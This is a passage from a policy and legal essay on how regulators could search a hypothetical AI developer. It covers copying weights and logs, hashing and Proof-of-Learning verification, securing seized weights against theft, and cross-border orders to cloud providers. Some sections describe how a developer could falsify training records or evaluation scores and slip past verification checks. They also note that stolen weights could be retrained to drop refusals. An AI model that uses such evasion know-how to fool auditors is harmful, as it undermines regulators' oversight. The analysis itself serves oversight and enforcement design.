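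Arnold's presumption is a good starting point for an AI developer because most of its evidence is electronic. But an expert can't copy a device that nobody produces. In litigation over a Russian billionaire's divorce, a search produced 58 devices, 47 of which seemed to belong to the couple's son, according to a 2020 judgment on The National Archives website. Somebody appeared to have hidden them. If the engineer had seen a manager save the original test answers to a laptop, the regulator would still need people to go in and look for the laptop.

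An imaging order can also affect people who have nothing to do with the case. In *Vneshprombank LLC v Georgy Ivanovich Bedzhamov*, a Russian bank in liquidation obtained an order to copy devices at premises used by a firm that advised the defendant. The firm's other clients were mostly Russian exiles who had received or were seeking political asylum, and nobody had told the court that their data might be there. A regulator applying for an order against Larkfield should tell the judge whose data each storage account contains and whether it includes customers' conversations.

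### Continued inspections in Brussels

The European Commission also copies data before reading it, but it does the reading itself. During a 2009 raid on the cable maker Nexans, its inspectors found that someone had erased an employee's hard drive after the raid began. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*, they recovered some of the files, copied the drive and took two sealed copies to Brussels. They gave Nexans' lawyers a third copy and opened the sealed ones a month later.

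Nexans argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-606/18 P / Judgment* (2020) records that the Court of Justice of the EU dismissed the company's appeal. The Commission may copy data without examining them first and continue the inspection at its own offices. But it must not intrude on the company's rights more than it would have on site, and it must repay any extra costs caused only by the move.

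The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2021), revised in 2024, describes how inspectors handle copied data they have not yet searched. They put the copy in a sealed envelope and invite the company to watch as they open it and examine the contents. Before documents enter the case file, the company can check the selection for privileged or irrelevant material. At the end, the inspectors wipe the company's data from their equipment so that no known method can recover it, but the Commission keeps the documents it has selected.

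These examinations can continue for months after an inspection. The Commission inspected the energy drink maker Red Bull in March 2023, then examined its documents in Brussels for a week in June and again from 29 August to 29 September. Red Bull challenged the original decision to inspect and lost in October 2025. White & Case's *Dawn Raid Analysis Quarterly* (2025) explains that the EU's General Court judged that decision by the circumstances in which the Commission made it. Complaints about the handling of data or the move to Brussels would need separate proceedings.

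Red Bull also asked the Commission to pay for its lawyers in Brussels. The Commission repaid travel and accommodation but refused the legal fees. *Red Bull denied bid for compensation for legal fees* (Boyce, 2026) put the sum in dispute at €300,000. The General Court sided with the Commission in April 2026. According to the press release *Antitrust investigations* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Red Bull would probably have used lawyers throughout if the inspection had continued at its own offices, so their fees did not result from the move alone.

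Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* points out that the ruling still lets a company recover legal fees for work that only the move made necessary, but Red Bull never provided the breakdown the Commission had requested. Red Bull has appealed. EU Law Radar's *Case C-726/26 P, Red Bull v Commission* reports that one of Red Bull's arguments links the repayment amount to whether the continued inspection was disproportionate.

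Mayer Brown expects continued inspections to become the norm, mostly at the companies' expense, and expects a draft of new EU inspection rules in the first half of 2027. Under the Red Bull ruling, an authority that copies too much passes much of the cost of reading it on to the company. An AI developer holds far more data than a drinks company, so a statute for AI inspections should limit the examination to perhaps 30 days and make the regulator pay the developer's reasonable legal costs after that.

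### How long it takes to copy a model

The figures below are illustrative and start from the earlier example of a trillion-weight model that fills 2 terabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger because it also includes numbers that the training program uses to adjust each weight. At 14 bytes per weight, it would fill 14 terabytes. The last row assumes a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of training logs.

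| | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| One full checkpoint (14 terabytes) | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Logs (1 petabyte) | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |

Copying is often slower in practice, since the storage at both ends has to keep up with the connection. Bates Wells supervised a search in which copying took nearly three days because of one very large server that nobody could move, and a locksmith had to secure the premises overnight.

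Under the English model order, a company may not use a device or online account until the expert has finished copying. This is a nuisance for the owner of a phone, but Larkfield could lose access to its log storage for more than nine days. If losing access stopped the cluster of 100,000 processors in the earlier example, the loss would be about $44 million.

A snapshot would avoid most of this. Many storage systems can preserve the contents of an account as they stood at a particular moment while staff go on working. The order should let Larkfield resume work as soon as the expert has made a snapshot and confirmed that nobody at the company can delete it. The expert could then copy from the snapshot over the following days.

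It also makes sense to copy the smallest records first. Two million test answers of 5,000 characters each would fill 10 gigabytes, which takes eight seconds to copy at 10 gigabits per second. These answers are at much greater risk than the logs, but an expert who started with the logs might not reach them until the following week.

### What an inspector can learn from weights

The weights reveal little about how a developer made them. An expert can see how many there are and how they are arranged, but can't tell from the files what data the developer used, when it trained the model or how much computation the training took.

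Larkfield's duty to report depends on how much computation it used in training. For a simple language model, a common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with a trillion weights would reach the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Larkfield's two projects together used enough computation to train such a model on about 23 trillion. If the company said it had stopped at 15 trillion, nobody could disprove this by opening the weights file. The model might do better in tests than expected after 15 trillion tokens, but better data could also explain that.

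Comparing two sets of weights is more useful. Models that start from different random numbers do not match weight by weight, even if they behave alike. Successive checkpoints from one training run usually resemble each other, although less so as training continues. A close match between the last checkpoint of Larkfield's first project and an early checkpoint from the second would therefore be strong evidence that the second project continued the first.

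To investigate the altered scores, the expert would have to run the models. Repeating the hacking tests might not be conclusive, because scores can change with the instructions, the software tools available to the model and the number of attempts allowed. The expert would need the original test settings from Larkfield's records. The stored answers allow a more direct check, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. An expert can use these probabilities to work out how likely each version of the model was to produce the answers. If the earlier checkpoint was far more likely to produce them than the finished model, they probably came from the checkpoint.

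That would show whose answers they were, but only messages or witnesses could show who put the scores in the finished model's records and why. Somebody might, for example, have chosen the wrong file from a menu.

### Fixing a file's identity

The digital fingerprints proposed earlier for the list of copied files are cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short number, often 32 bytes long, that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash when a modern method is used. A program that processes a gigabyte per second can hash a 2-terabyte model in about half an hour.

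If anyone claimed a year after the search that the expert had tampered with the evidence, either side could check the claim without trusting the other side or the expert, by repeating the calculation and comparing the result with the list.

But a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. If Larkfield's staff replaced the scores with false ones last winter, a hash made during the search would show only that the false scores hadn't changed since the search. Different hashes also don't prove that two models are different, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

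Hashes would be much more useful if developers made them during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that takes training jobs from engineers and records hashes of the data, the model and the results. Someone can later upload a file and check whether it matches. Such a platform might have exposed the replacement of Larkfield's scores if it had recorded the originals. But the prototype handles only fairly simple jobs, such as sorting images into categories or predicting a number from a table.

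A developer can send a regulator a single hash that covers all its files. It hashes each file, hashes those hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results until one hash remains, called a Merkle root. If Larkfield had deposited a Merkle root with the regulator every night, it would have revealed practically nothing about its work. To prove later that a particular file was among a million that day, it would need to produce only the file and about 20 hashes. A law requiring these nightly deposits would make some surprise searches unnecessary, because any change a manager made to an old record would be detectable.

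### Checking whether a training record is true

A developer could still write a false record and hash it the same day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the training itself. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method called Proof-of-Learning, in which the developer saves regular checkpoints and records the data used between them. A checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and sees whether the result matches.

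Checking a sample can work well. Suppose Larkfield had divided its training into 10,000 equal intervals and falsified 5 per cent of them. A checker who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The two projects used 96 million processor-hours, so the check would take 576,000. At 2 dollars an hour, it would cost about 1.2 million dollars, which is affordable for a regulator investigating a model that cost 192 million dollars to train.

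Storage is a bigger obstacle. Ten thousand full checkpoints of 14 terabytes each would fill 140 petabytes, and no developer would normally keep them all. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by recording the checkpoints of each epoch (one pass through the training data) as a Merkle root and keeping only the intervals later chosen for checking, so it needs to store no more than one epoch's checkpoints at a time. But a large language model may go through most of its data only once, so one epoch may be nearly the whole run.

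Results also vary slightly when nobody cheats, because processors can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. A checker has to allow for these small differences, which can conceal cheating. *OVIG* (2026) warns that concealment becomes easier as the intervals between checkpoints grow. It instead compares gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, and measures how much they normally vary. Mathematical proofs that a computer performed every step correctly would leave less room for cheating, but *OVIG* judges that they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

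*SciCheck* cites work showing that someone can fake a training record that passes the Proof-of-Learning check with less computation than honest training takes. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which uses a compact record of each training step, reports that an attacker who got a false step past its check would probably also change the model's performance noticeably. The paper also requires checking to take substantially less computation than repeating the whole run, but it doesn't demonstrate that its method achieves this.

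Larkfield's alleged deception also differs from those researchers usually try to prevent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses "glue-ing", in which a developer presents pieces of different training runs as one, whereas the engineer says Larkfield presented one run as two. Each project could pass a separate check, because all the training Larkfield reported for it took place. The method in *Training Witnesses* does not cover where a model's starting weights came from, so that developers can use it when they build on existing models. Larkfield's second project would therefore look like ordinary further training.

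A much simpler test would be for the checker to compare hashes. If the first project's last checkpoint has the same hash as the second project's starting weights, the second project continued the first. If Larkfield had changed the file format, the hashes would differ, but the expert could still compare the weights directly. Hardware could eventually provide records that are harder to fake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that processors occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. None of these methods can recover records that Larkfield never made or has already deleted.

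### The danger of a second copy

Someone who steals a model's weights and knows its design has a working model, whereas someone who steals a company's drawings still has to build the machine. A 2-terabyte model would fit on 16 processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each. At the earlier price of 2 dollars an hour per processor, a thief could rent them for 32 dollars an hour. The thief could also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Larkfield could not cut off the thief's access as it could a customer's.

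Developers therefore guard weights more closely than most business records. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described 38 ways of attacking them and proposed five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, to give itself time to notice a theft.

Such limits create a problem for a surprise search, because an expert copying 2 terabytes over the network would look just like a thief. Larkfield would have to lift its protection based on a document it had first seen an hour earlier, so a forged court order might be a good way to steal a model. Larkfield should be able to call the court, on a number it has found itself, to confirm the order before anything leaves its systems. This would take a few minutes, and a freeze on deletions could protect the evidence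 in the meantime.

The existing rules say little about how copies must be kept secure. Under the English model order, the expert promises to keep the two copies safely, which is vague but adequate for most business emails. The European Commission must consider whether the experts who evaluate models for it have security protocols, and the experts must maintain appropriate ones, but its 2026 regulation sets no particular level of security. An order that allowed experts to remove weights should require protection at least as good as the developer's own, which few forensic firms could provide for a leading AI model.

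It is usually safest to examine the weights on Larkfield's own machines, because no new copy leaves the company. The hardware to run the model is also already there. But Larkfield's engineers control those machines and could watch the tests, slow them down or substitute a safer model. The expert could reduce the risk of substitution by checking the hash of the weights before each session and loading them with separate software. This might not be enough if the expert had reason to think the machines had been tampered with.

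Removal to secure custody solves that problem and protects the evidence if Larkfield tries to destroy it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, and a court could use such a centre to test Larkfield's model. The disadvantage is that a second site would then hold material worth stealing. Building and staffing the centre would also take time, so a legislature should start before the first search.

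The European Commission's explanatory note allows a useful compromise, in which inspectors leave the sealed envelope with the company and return later to search the contents. For the finished model, the expert could put an encrypted copy on a drive, seal the drive and leave it in Larkfield's safe, while the court kept the decryption key. Larkfield could still destroy the drive, but the court would know it had done so.

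The earlier checkpoint needs different treatment because Larkfield may be glad if it is lost. The expert should take away an encrypted copy and give the key to the court, so that a thief would have to break into two places to read it. A judge could release the key for tests on Larkfield's machines or, if those proved unreliable, in the trusted data centre. When the case ended, the court could destroy its copies of the key, which would make even a secret copy of the drive unreadable.

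## Searching a developer whose evidence is spread across cloud providers

An expert can copy or seal Larkfield's files only after getting access to them, and most are on other companies' computers. Suppose Larkfield's only office is in Toronto. It ran the first training project with Ashdown, a Canadian cloud provider with a data centre in Quebec. It ran the second with Merrow, an American provider that keeps Larkfield's files in Ireland. Those files include the finished weights, the earlier checkpoint and the original test answers. Ashdown and Merrow are invented. Larkfield's third provider runs its chatbot and has nothing the regulator needs.

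### Premises, possession and control

Premises are the places an order lets searchers enter, such as an office or a home. Possession means actually having a thing, while control means being entitled to get it or to decide what happens to it, wherever it is. Under England's rules on showing documents to an opponent, for example, a document is in a party's control if the party has a right to inspect or copy it.

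Piller's agent kept most of its papers at its premises, so a search there reached things the agent both possessed and controlled. At Larkfield, only the laptops fit that description.

| Evidence | Where it is | Who possesses it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff laptops | Toronto | Larkfield | Larkfield |
| Logs of the first project | Quebec | Ashdown | Larkfield |
| Logs of the second project, weights, checkpoint and test answers | Ireland | Merrow | Larkfield |
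| Records of the computing Larkfield rented | Quebec and the United States | Ashdown and Merrow | Ashdown and Merrow |
| A manager's own phone | With the manager | The manager | The manager |

The Canadian test for a search order requires the party being searched to "have" the evidence, and Larkfield might argue that it does not "have" the test answers. A court would probably reject this, because Larkfield can open or delete the answers whenever it likes, but a statute should say "possession or control" to avoid the argument.

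Entering Merrow's data centre in Ireland would not help searchers much, and a Canadian judge could not authorise it anyway. Large providers split files into pieces and spread them over many disks that other customers also use, so searchers could not find a drive that held only Larkfield's files. They would go to the Toronto office mainly to find the people and devices that can open the accounts.

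### Data that staff can open from Toronto

The simplest approach is to order Larkfield to open its accounts to the expert. The order is addressed to the company, so it can cover files the company controls in another country. The English search order of 2018 likewise required the defendant to open online storage.

Canadian tax officials faced a similar problem in the Federal Court of Appeal's *eBay Canada Limited v. Minister of National Revenue* (2008). They wanted the names, addresses and gross sales of about 10,000 Canadian "PowerSellers", or high-volume eBay sellers, to check whether the sellers had reported their income. eBay Canada's staff used this information in their work, but it was on the parent company's servers in California, and a Swiss company in the group maintained it. eBay Canada argued that the information was outside Canada and that the officials had therefore used the wrong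 legal power to demand it.

Mr Justice Evans held that the information was in Canada as well as California, because staff in Toronto or Vancouver could bring it up with the click of a mouse, as easily as they could open a filing cabinet. eBay's lawyer conceded that the information would be in Canada if staff had downloaded it, and Evans thought it "formalistic in the extreme" to let the result depend on whether they had done so.

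On this reasoning, Larkfield's logs in Ireland are also in Toronto if people there use them. But Evans was interpreting the word "located" in a tax statute, and he relied on the facts that eBay Canada's agreements with its parent allowed disclosure under a court order and that nobody outside Canada had to do anything. If only an administrator in Portugal could open a file, Larkfield could argue that its case is different. The reasoning could also let several countries claim the same data, since Larkfield's files would arguably be in Portugal whenever the administrator logged in from there.

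### Asking the provider for information

The regulator needs an order against the cloud provider if it doesn't trust Larkfield's staff to open the right accounts, or if it wants the provider to lock the accounts before the staff know about the search.

A Norwich Pharmacal order requires someone who has become mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose information about it. In the original 1973 case, a company knew that somebody was importing a chemical that infringed its patent, but did not know who. The House of Lords ordered the British customs authority, which had the importers' names, to disclose them.

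Before ordering a third party to disclose information, Canadian courts ask whether the applicant has a reasonable claim, whether the third party was involved in the events and whether there is any other practicable source. They also consider who should pay the third party's costs and whether disclosure is in the interests of justice. A reasonable claim is much easier to show than a strong prima facie case. A regulator that knew only about the data centre's unusual electricity use might therefore be able to get an order that makes the owner say who had rented the machines and forbids the owner to warn the customer. It would still need some evidence of a breach, because courts refuse these orders to applicants who are only searching for a possible case.

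Ashdown and Merrow rented out the processors for the unreported training, so a court could find that they had innocently helped Larkfield break the reporting rule. Merrow's connection with the altered scores is weaker because it only stored the files. That makes it more like a mere witness, and courts have traditionally not used these orders against mere witnesses.

The order works best for the providers' own records of what Larkfield rented, which are short and easy to read. It would be less useful for files that Larkfield had encrypted with its own keys. An English court would also find it hard to use the order against a provider abroad. Since 2022, applicants in England have been able to serve claims for such orders in other countries, but mainly to identify a wrongdoer or trace property, and the regulator already knows who Larkfield is.

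### Ordering a provider to act abroad

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor, Datalink, of relabelling one of Equustek's products and using Equustek's trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling through its websites from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from search results on google.ca only, and Datalink moved the material to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to stop listing Datalink's websites anywhere in the world.

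The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. The courts in British Columbia had authority over Google because it did business there. A court with authority over a company can control what it does anywhere in the world if the order would not work otherwise. Google had done nothing wrong, but Datalink could not run a viable business without appearing in Google's search results.

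The judge who made the order had compared Google to a warehouse that stores and ships a defendant's goods. A court could order the warehouse to freeze the goods, even if customers in other countries were waiting for them. The comparison fits a cloud provider even better than a search engine. If Merrow sold its services in Canada, a judge in Toronto could order Merrow to stop anyone from deleting Larkfield's files in Ireland.

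But Google had a chance to argue against the order and admitted that obeying it would cause little inconvenience. Merrow would receive its order without warning, so it should be able to go to the judge the same day if the order would damage its service. The two dissenting judges in *Equustek* also objected that the supposedly temporary order was in effect final, since Equustek had little reason left to go to trial. To avoid this objection, a freeze on Larkfield's files could expire after 14 days unless a judge renewed it with both sides present.

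The majority said Google could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order if it had evidence that obeying would break another country's law. Google later persuaded a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. A British Columbia judge still refused to cancel the order in 2018, because American law did not forbid Google from removing the websites. Similar reasoning could help the regulator with Merrow, because a law that stops a provider from handing over files may not stop it from keeping them.

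### American and European limits on disclosure

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids cloud providers to reveal the contents of customers' communications to a private litigant unless the customer consents. A Canadian judge could order Larkfield to consent. This would help with access after the search but not before it, because Larkfield would have to know about the order.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 amended that statute after Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails that it kept in Ireland. American authorities with a valid warrant can now obtain data that a provider possesses or controls, wherever the provider stores it. They could get Larkfield's files from Merrow without asking Ireland. The Act does not give a Canadian regulator this power. It allows the United States to make agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to American providers, and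 agreements took effect with the United Kingdom in 2022 and Australia in 2024. But they cover only serious crime, which would probably exclude a failure to report a training run.

American agencies can also require a provider to preserve a customer's existing records for 90 days, and renew the request once, without going to a judge. A Canadian regulator could ask an American agency with an interest in the case to do this on the morning of the search.

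The EU's Data Act restricts what Merrow may do with the files in Ireland. Cloud providers must take measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data, such as model weights, where this would conflict with EU or national law. Without a treaty, a provider may obey a foreign court's order to hand over data only under certain conditions, such as that the order is specific and that a court can review the provider's objections. Ordering Merrow to preserve the files where they are is therefore a safer first step. The two sides can argue later about whether anyone in Canada may see them.

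### A server that several companies shared

Orders to copy data can affect a provider's other customers. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), tax auditors wanted a copy of everything on a server that three companies used. One company was willing to give the auditors access but objected to a full copy, because the server belonged to another company and held other people's files. The companies eventually handed over a sealed backup tape and complained.

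The European Court of Human Rights found, by five votes to two, that Norway had not violated the companies' rights. The companies had not kept their files clearly separate, and the auditors did not have to rely on them to identify the relevant files. There were also safeguards against abuse, since the tax authority had announced its audit about a year in advance, the companies could complain and attend when officials opened the tape, and officials had to destroy their copies after the review.

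A surprise search cannot include a year's notice. Cloud providers also already separate their customers by account for billing, so there is less excuse for copying other customers' data. Merrow could copy only Larkfield's accounts. But if Larkfield shared an account with another company, the judgment suggests that Larkfield could not use the mixed data as a reason to keep the expert out.

### Nuctech's mailboxes in China

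In April 2024 European Commission inspectors visited the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to look for evidence that foreign subsidies had given it an unfair advantage. They asked for several employees' mailboxes. Nuctech's European companies replied that the mailboxes were on their parent company's servers in China. The Commission told them to place a legal hold on the mailboxes, so that nothing would be deleted, and then to provide the data.

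The companies asked the General Court to suspend the inspection decision and these requests, but its president refused in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). The president found that the companies had not explained why they could not reach the mailboxes, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. The companies said that handing over the data could be a crime in China, but they had not shown that the Chinese provisions applied to these messages or that they had asked for permission to export the messages. The president added that if the Commission could not demand such data, companies would have a reason to store it outside the EU to frustrate investigations.

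In the ruling, the president decided only that the companies had not justified a suspension. Junck, Simon and colleagues, on a New York University blog, go too far when they say it held that EU subsidiaries can lawfully be required to give access to data held by a parent abroad. The companies lost an appeal in March 2025, mainly because they had not shown that complying would cause serious and irreparable harm, as Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) explains. The main case was still awaiting judgment in June 2026.

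At the hearing that April, the judges considered whether the data was "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", according to Van Bael & Bellis (2026), the law firm acting for Nuctech. The dispute had come down to 21 mailboxes, which Nuctech had archived in China before it came under suspicion. Crofts (2026) reported in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* that Nuctech defended its freedom to organise its computer systems. The Commission's lawyers replied that companies active in Europe had to follow its rules and not hinder its investigations.

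On 15 May, before the judgment, China's Ministry of Justice announced that no organisation or individual should implement the EU's cross-border measures against Nuctech or help to do so (Yang, 2026, *China hits back in EU subsidy probe dispute*). In August it made a similar announcement about an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026). A company that hinders an EU subsidy inspection can face a fine of up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay (Wolters Kluwer, *Scanning for foreign subsidies*). Nuctech may therefore have to disobey either China or the EU.

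If Larkfield had archived the original test answers with a provider in China, an order from Toronto might not even get them preserved. To prevent theft, developers may also stop most employees from opening the weights, so a rule that covered only what staff could open from their laptops would miss the best-guarded files. A better rule would cover any file that someone at the company could grant access to. A statute could also require developers to keep a copy of their training logs and evaluation records in the regulator's own country.

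Courts need a penalty for cases where the records stay abroad. Under the Canadian tax law in the eBay case, a person who fails to produce foreign documents on request can lose the right to use them in court later. This would do little to deter Larkfield from withholding the missing test answers if they proved that it had altered the scores. A judge should be able to assume that the answers prove this, unless Larkfield made a real effort to get them.

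### Planned EU rules for cloud data

The European Commission is preparing a new regulation on competition inspections. In *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, A&O Shearman expected a proposal before the end of 2026, but in June Mayer Brown expected a draft in the first half of 2027.

Mayer Brown thinks the Commission will probably claim a right to any data accessible from the premises it inspects. It also expects the Commission to gain the power to issue preservation orders, which it already has under its rules for online platforms. The Commission had considered inspecting companies without visiting them, but it now seems likely to use remote inspection only to review data it has already secured at the premises or through a preservation order.

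Businesses object that officials should not have a right to see a file just because it can be opened from the office they are searching. At a multinational company, a single laptop might open nearly all the group's files. Mayer Brown's *Competition Dawn Raids* warns that access could become effectively limitless. This objection is strong against letting inspectors read whatever they can reach, but weaker against letting them preserve it until a judge decides what they may read.

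Businesses also say that having to preserve everything could paralyse their daily work. This is a real danger for an AI developer, because training programs routinely delete old checkpoints to make room for new ones. If Larkfield saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour, or 336 terabytes a day, and could not delete anything, it would fill 2,000 terabytes of free space in about six days and have to stop saving checkpoints. A preservation order should therefore list the projects it covers and leave out current training unrelated to the case.

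Britain has already made similar changes. Its competition authority can require companies to produce data they store remotely, and people must now preserve documents relevant to its investigations.

### The Japanese raid on a cloud provider

Japan's Fair Trade Commission inspected Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary on 25 February 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Microsoft Japan Raided for Alleged Biz Obstruction*, the commission suspected the company of telling business customers that they would have problems if they used cloud services other than Microsoft's Azure. It also suspected Microsoft of charging more for Microsoft 365 when customers ran it on a competitor's cloud. Arab News' *Microsoft Japan probed over alleged anti-trust violation* (2026) reported that Microsoft said it was cooperating. A week later, the commission asked other companies for information about Microsoft's practices,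 according to MLex's *Japan watchdog calls for input on Microsoft cloud, software practices* (2026).

It is unclear what the inspectors took. The suspicions concerned Microsoft's own prices and contracts, so the inspectors had little reason to take files that customers stored on Azure. The raid is therefore not a precedent for getting a developer's records through its provider, but it shows that a provider may itself be a suspect. If Merrow had advised Larkfield to split the training between two companies to avoid reporting it, the regulator would need a search order against Merrow too.

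### A morning in three countries

Larkfield's staff normally work in Toronto. Suppose that on the day of the search, a researcher is at a conference in Singapore and the administrator who manages the Merrow account is working from Lisbon. A colleague in Toronto manages the Ashdown account.

| Toronto time | Order served only at the office | Sealed orders also served on the providers |
|---|---|---|
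| 9.00 | The searchers wait outside | Ashdown and Merrow receive their orders |
| 9.20 | The searchers wait outside | Both providers confirm that they have made snapshots |
| 9.30 | The solicitor hands the order to the office manager | The solicitor does the same, and both providers block deletions |
| 9.33 | The receptionist messages a manager, who calls Lisbon | The receptionist and manager do the same |
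| 9.36 | The administrator in Lisbon deletes the test answers | The deletion fails, and Merrow records the attempt |
| 9.45 | The Toronto administrator blocks deletions at Ashdown, but cannot do so at Merrow | The court's specialist checks both locks |
| 10.00 | The researcher in Singapore deletes the earlier checkpoint | The deletion fails |
| Noon | A cleanup program deletes old messages stored at Merrow | The snapshot still contains the messages |

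If the regulator served the order only at the office, someone more than 5,000 kilometres away would destroy the test answers within six minutes of the solicitor's arrival, well before Larkfield's time to get legal advice ran out.

The Toronto court could punish Larkfield for this, but would find it harder to punish an administrator who stayed in Portugal. Merrow's records might show which account gave the command. Some storage services also keep deleted files for a few days, so an urgent order to Merrow that afternoon might still recover the test answers. But an administrator who had prepared for an inspection would probably have switched that feature off.

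Changing the administrators' passwords would not stop every deletion. Someone already logged in can often keep working after the change, and automated programs use their own access keys. A contractor may have permissions that the Toronto staff have forgotten. Larkfield could also ask Merrow to close the account, and if Merrow didn't know about the search, it might eventually delete the contents under its normal procedure.

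### Sealed orders, snapshots and administrators' rights

The court keeps a sealed order off the public record and temporarily forbids the recipient to reveal it. Cloud providers often promise in their contracts to tell customers about legal demands unless the law prevents it, so the order should forbid them to do so until the solicitor has served Larkfield, and for no more than 24 hours.

Authorities are used to coordinating searches. On 7 October 2026, Japanese investigators searched the country's four largest brewers simultaneously, starting at around 9 a.m. at Asahi, according to News On Japan's *Japan Beer Giants Raided Over Suspected Price-Fixing Cartel*. Reaching two providers should be easier because nobody has to enter their buildings. But an order sent to a provider's general legal address might wait for days, so the regulator should arrange an emergency contact in advance. The provider,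 like Larkfield, should be able to call the court to check the order.

The providers should make the snapshots first, because they may be able to do so without Larkfield noticing. They should store them in accounts that nobody at Larkfield can open. A block on deletions is more likely to set off an alert, and staff who saw it could start wiping their laptops and phones, so the providers should wait to apply the block until the solicitor walks in.

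Storing the snapshots would cost a modest amount. If they contain 1,000 terabytes of logs and 100 checkpoints of 14 terabytes each, they total 2,400 terabytes. At an assumed price of 20 dollars per terabyte a month, storage would cost 48,000 dollars a month. The applicant should pay this at first, as applicants normally pay an innocent third party's costs under a Norwich Pharmacal order, and a court could later order Larkfield to repay it.

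Suspending all the administrators' rights would be much more disruptive, because nobody could respond if the chatbot failed or hackers attacked the company that afternoon. The order should take away only the power to delete files covered by the search, change their encryption keys or give other people access to them. If Larkfield urgently needed to do one of these things, a named administrator could do it while the court's specialist watched.

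### When the provider has a stake in the developer

These arrangements rely on the providers to keep the search secret and follow instructions. But some cloud providers invest in AI developers or compete with them. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it, and they also develop their own models.

Suppose Merrow owns 15 per cent of Larkfield. A scandal at Larkfield could cost Merrow far more than the fine for leaking a court order, so Merrow would have a reason to warn Larkfield. If Merrow also trained its own models, it would learn from the order that a competitor was in trouble, and the snapshot might contain Larkfield's training methods.

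The order to Merrow should therefore identify the accounts and specify what Merrow must do with them, but leave out the accusations. Only a few named employees should know about the order, and they should promise not to tell the people who manage Merrow's investment or train its models. The snapshot should stay encrypted with a key that only the court holds, and Merrow should give the court a record of everyone who handled the snapshot.

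This might not be enough if Merrow had a lot of money at risk. The regulator could then treat the company more like a party to the search. A second supervising solicitor and a computer expert could arrive at Merrow's Canadian office at 9.30, just as the first solicitor entered Larkfield's, and watch Merrow's staff make the snapshot and block deletions. Merrow would have no time to warn anyone, but the administrator in Lisbon might delete the test answers before the snapshot was ready. The judge would have to decide which risk was greater. Ashdown has no stake in Larkfield, so it could still receive its order at 9.00.
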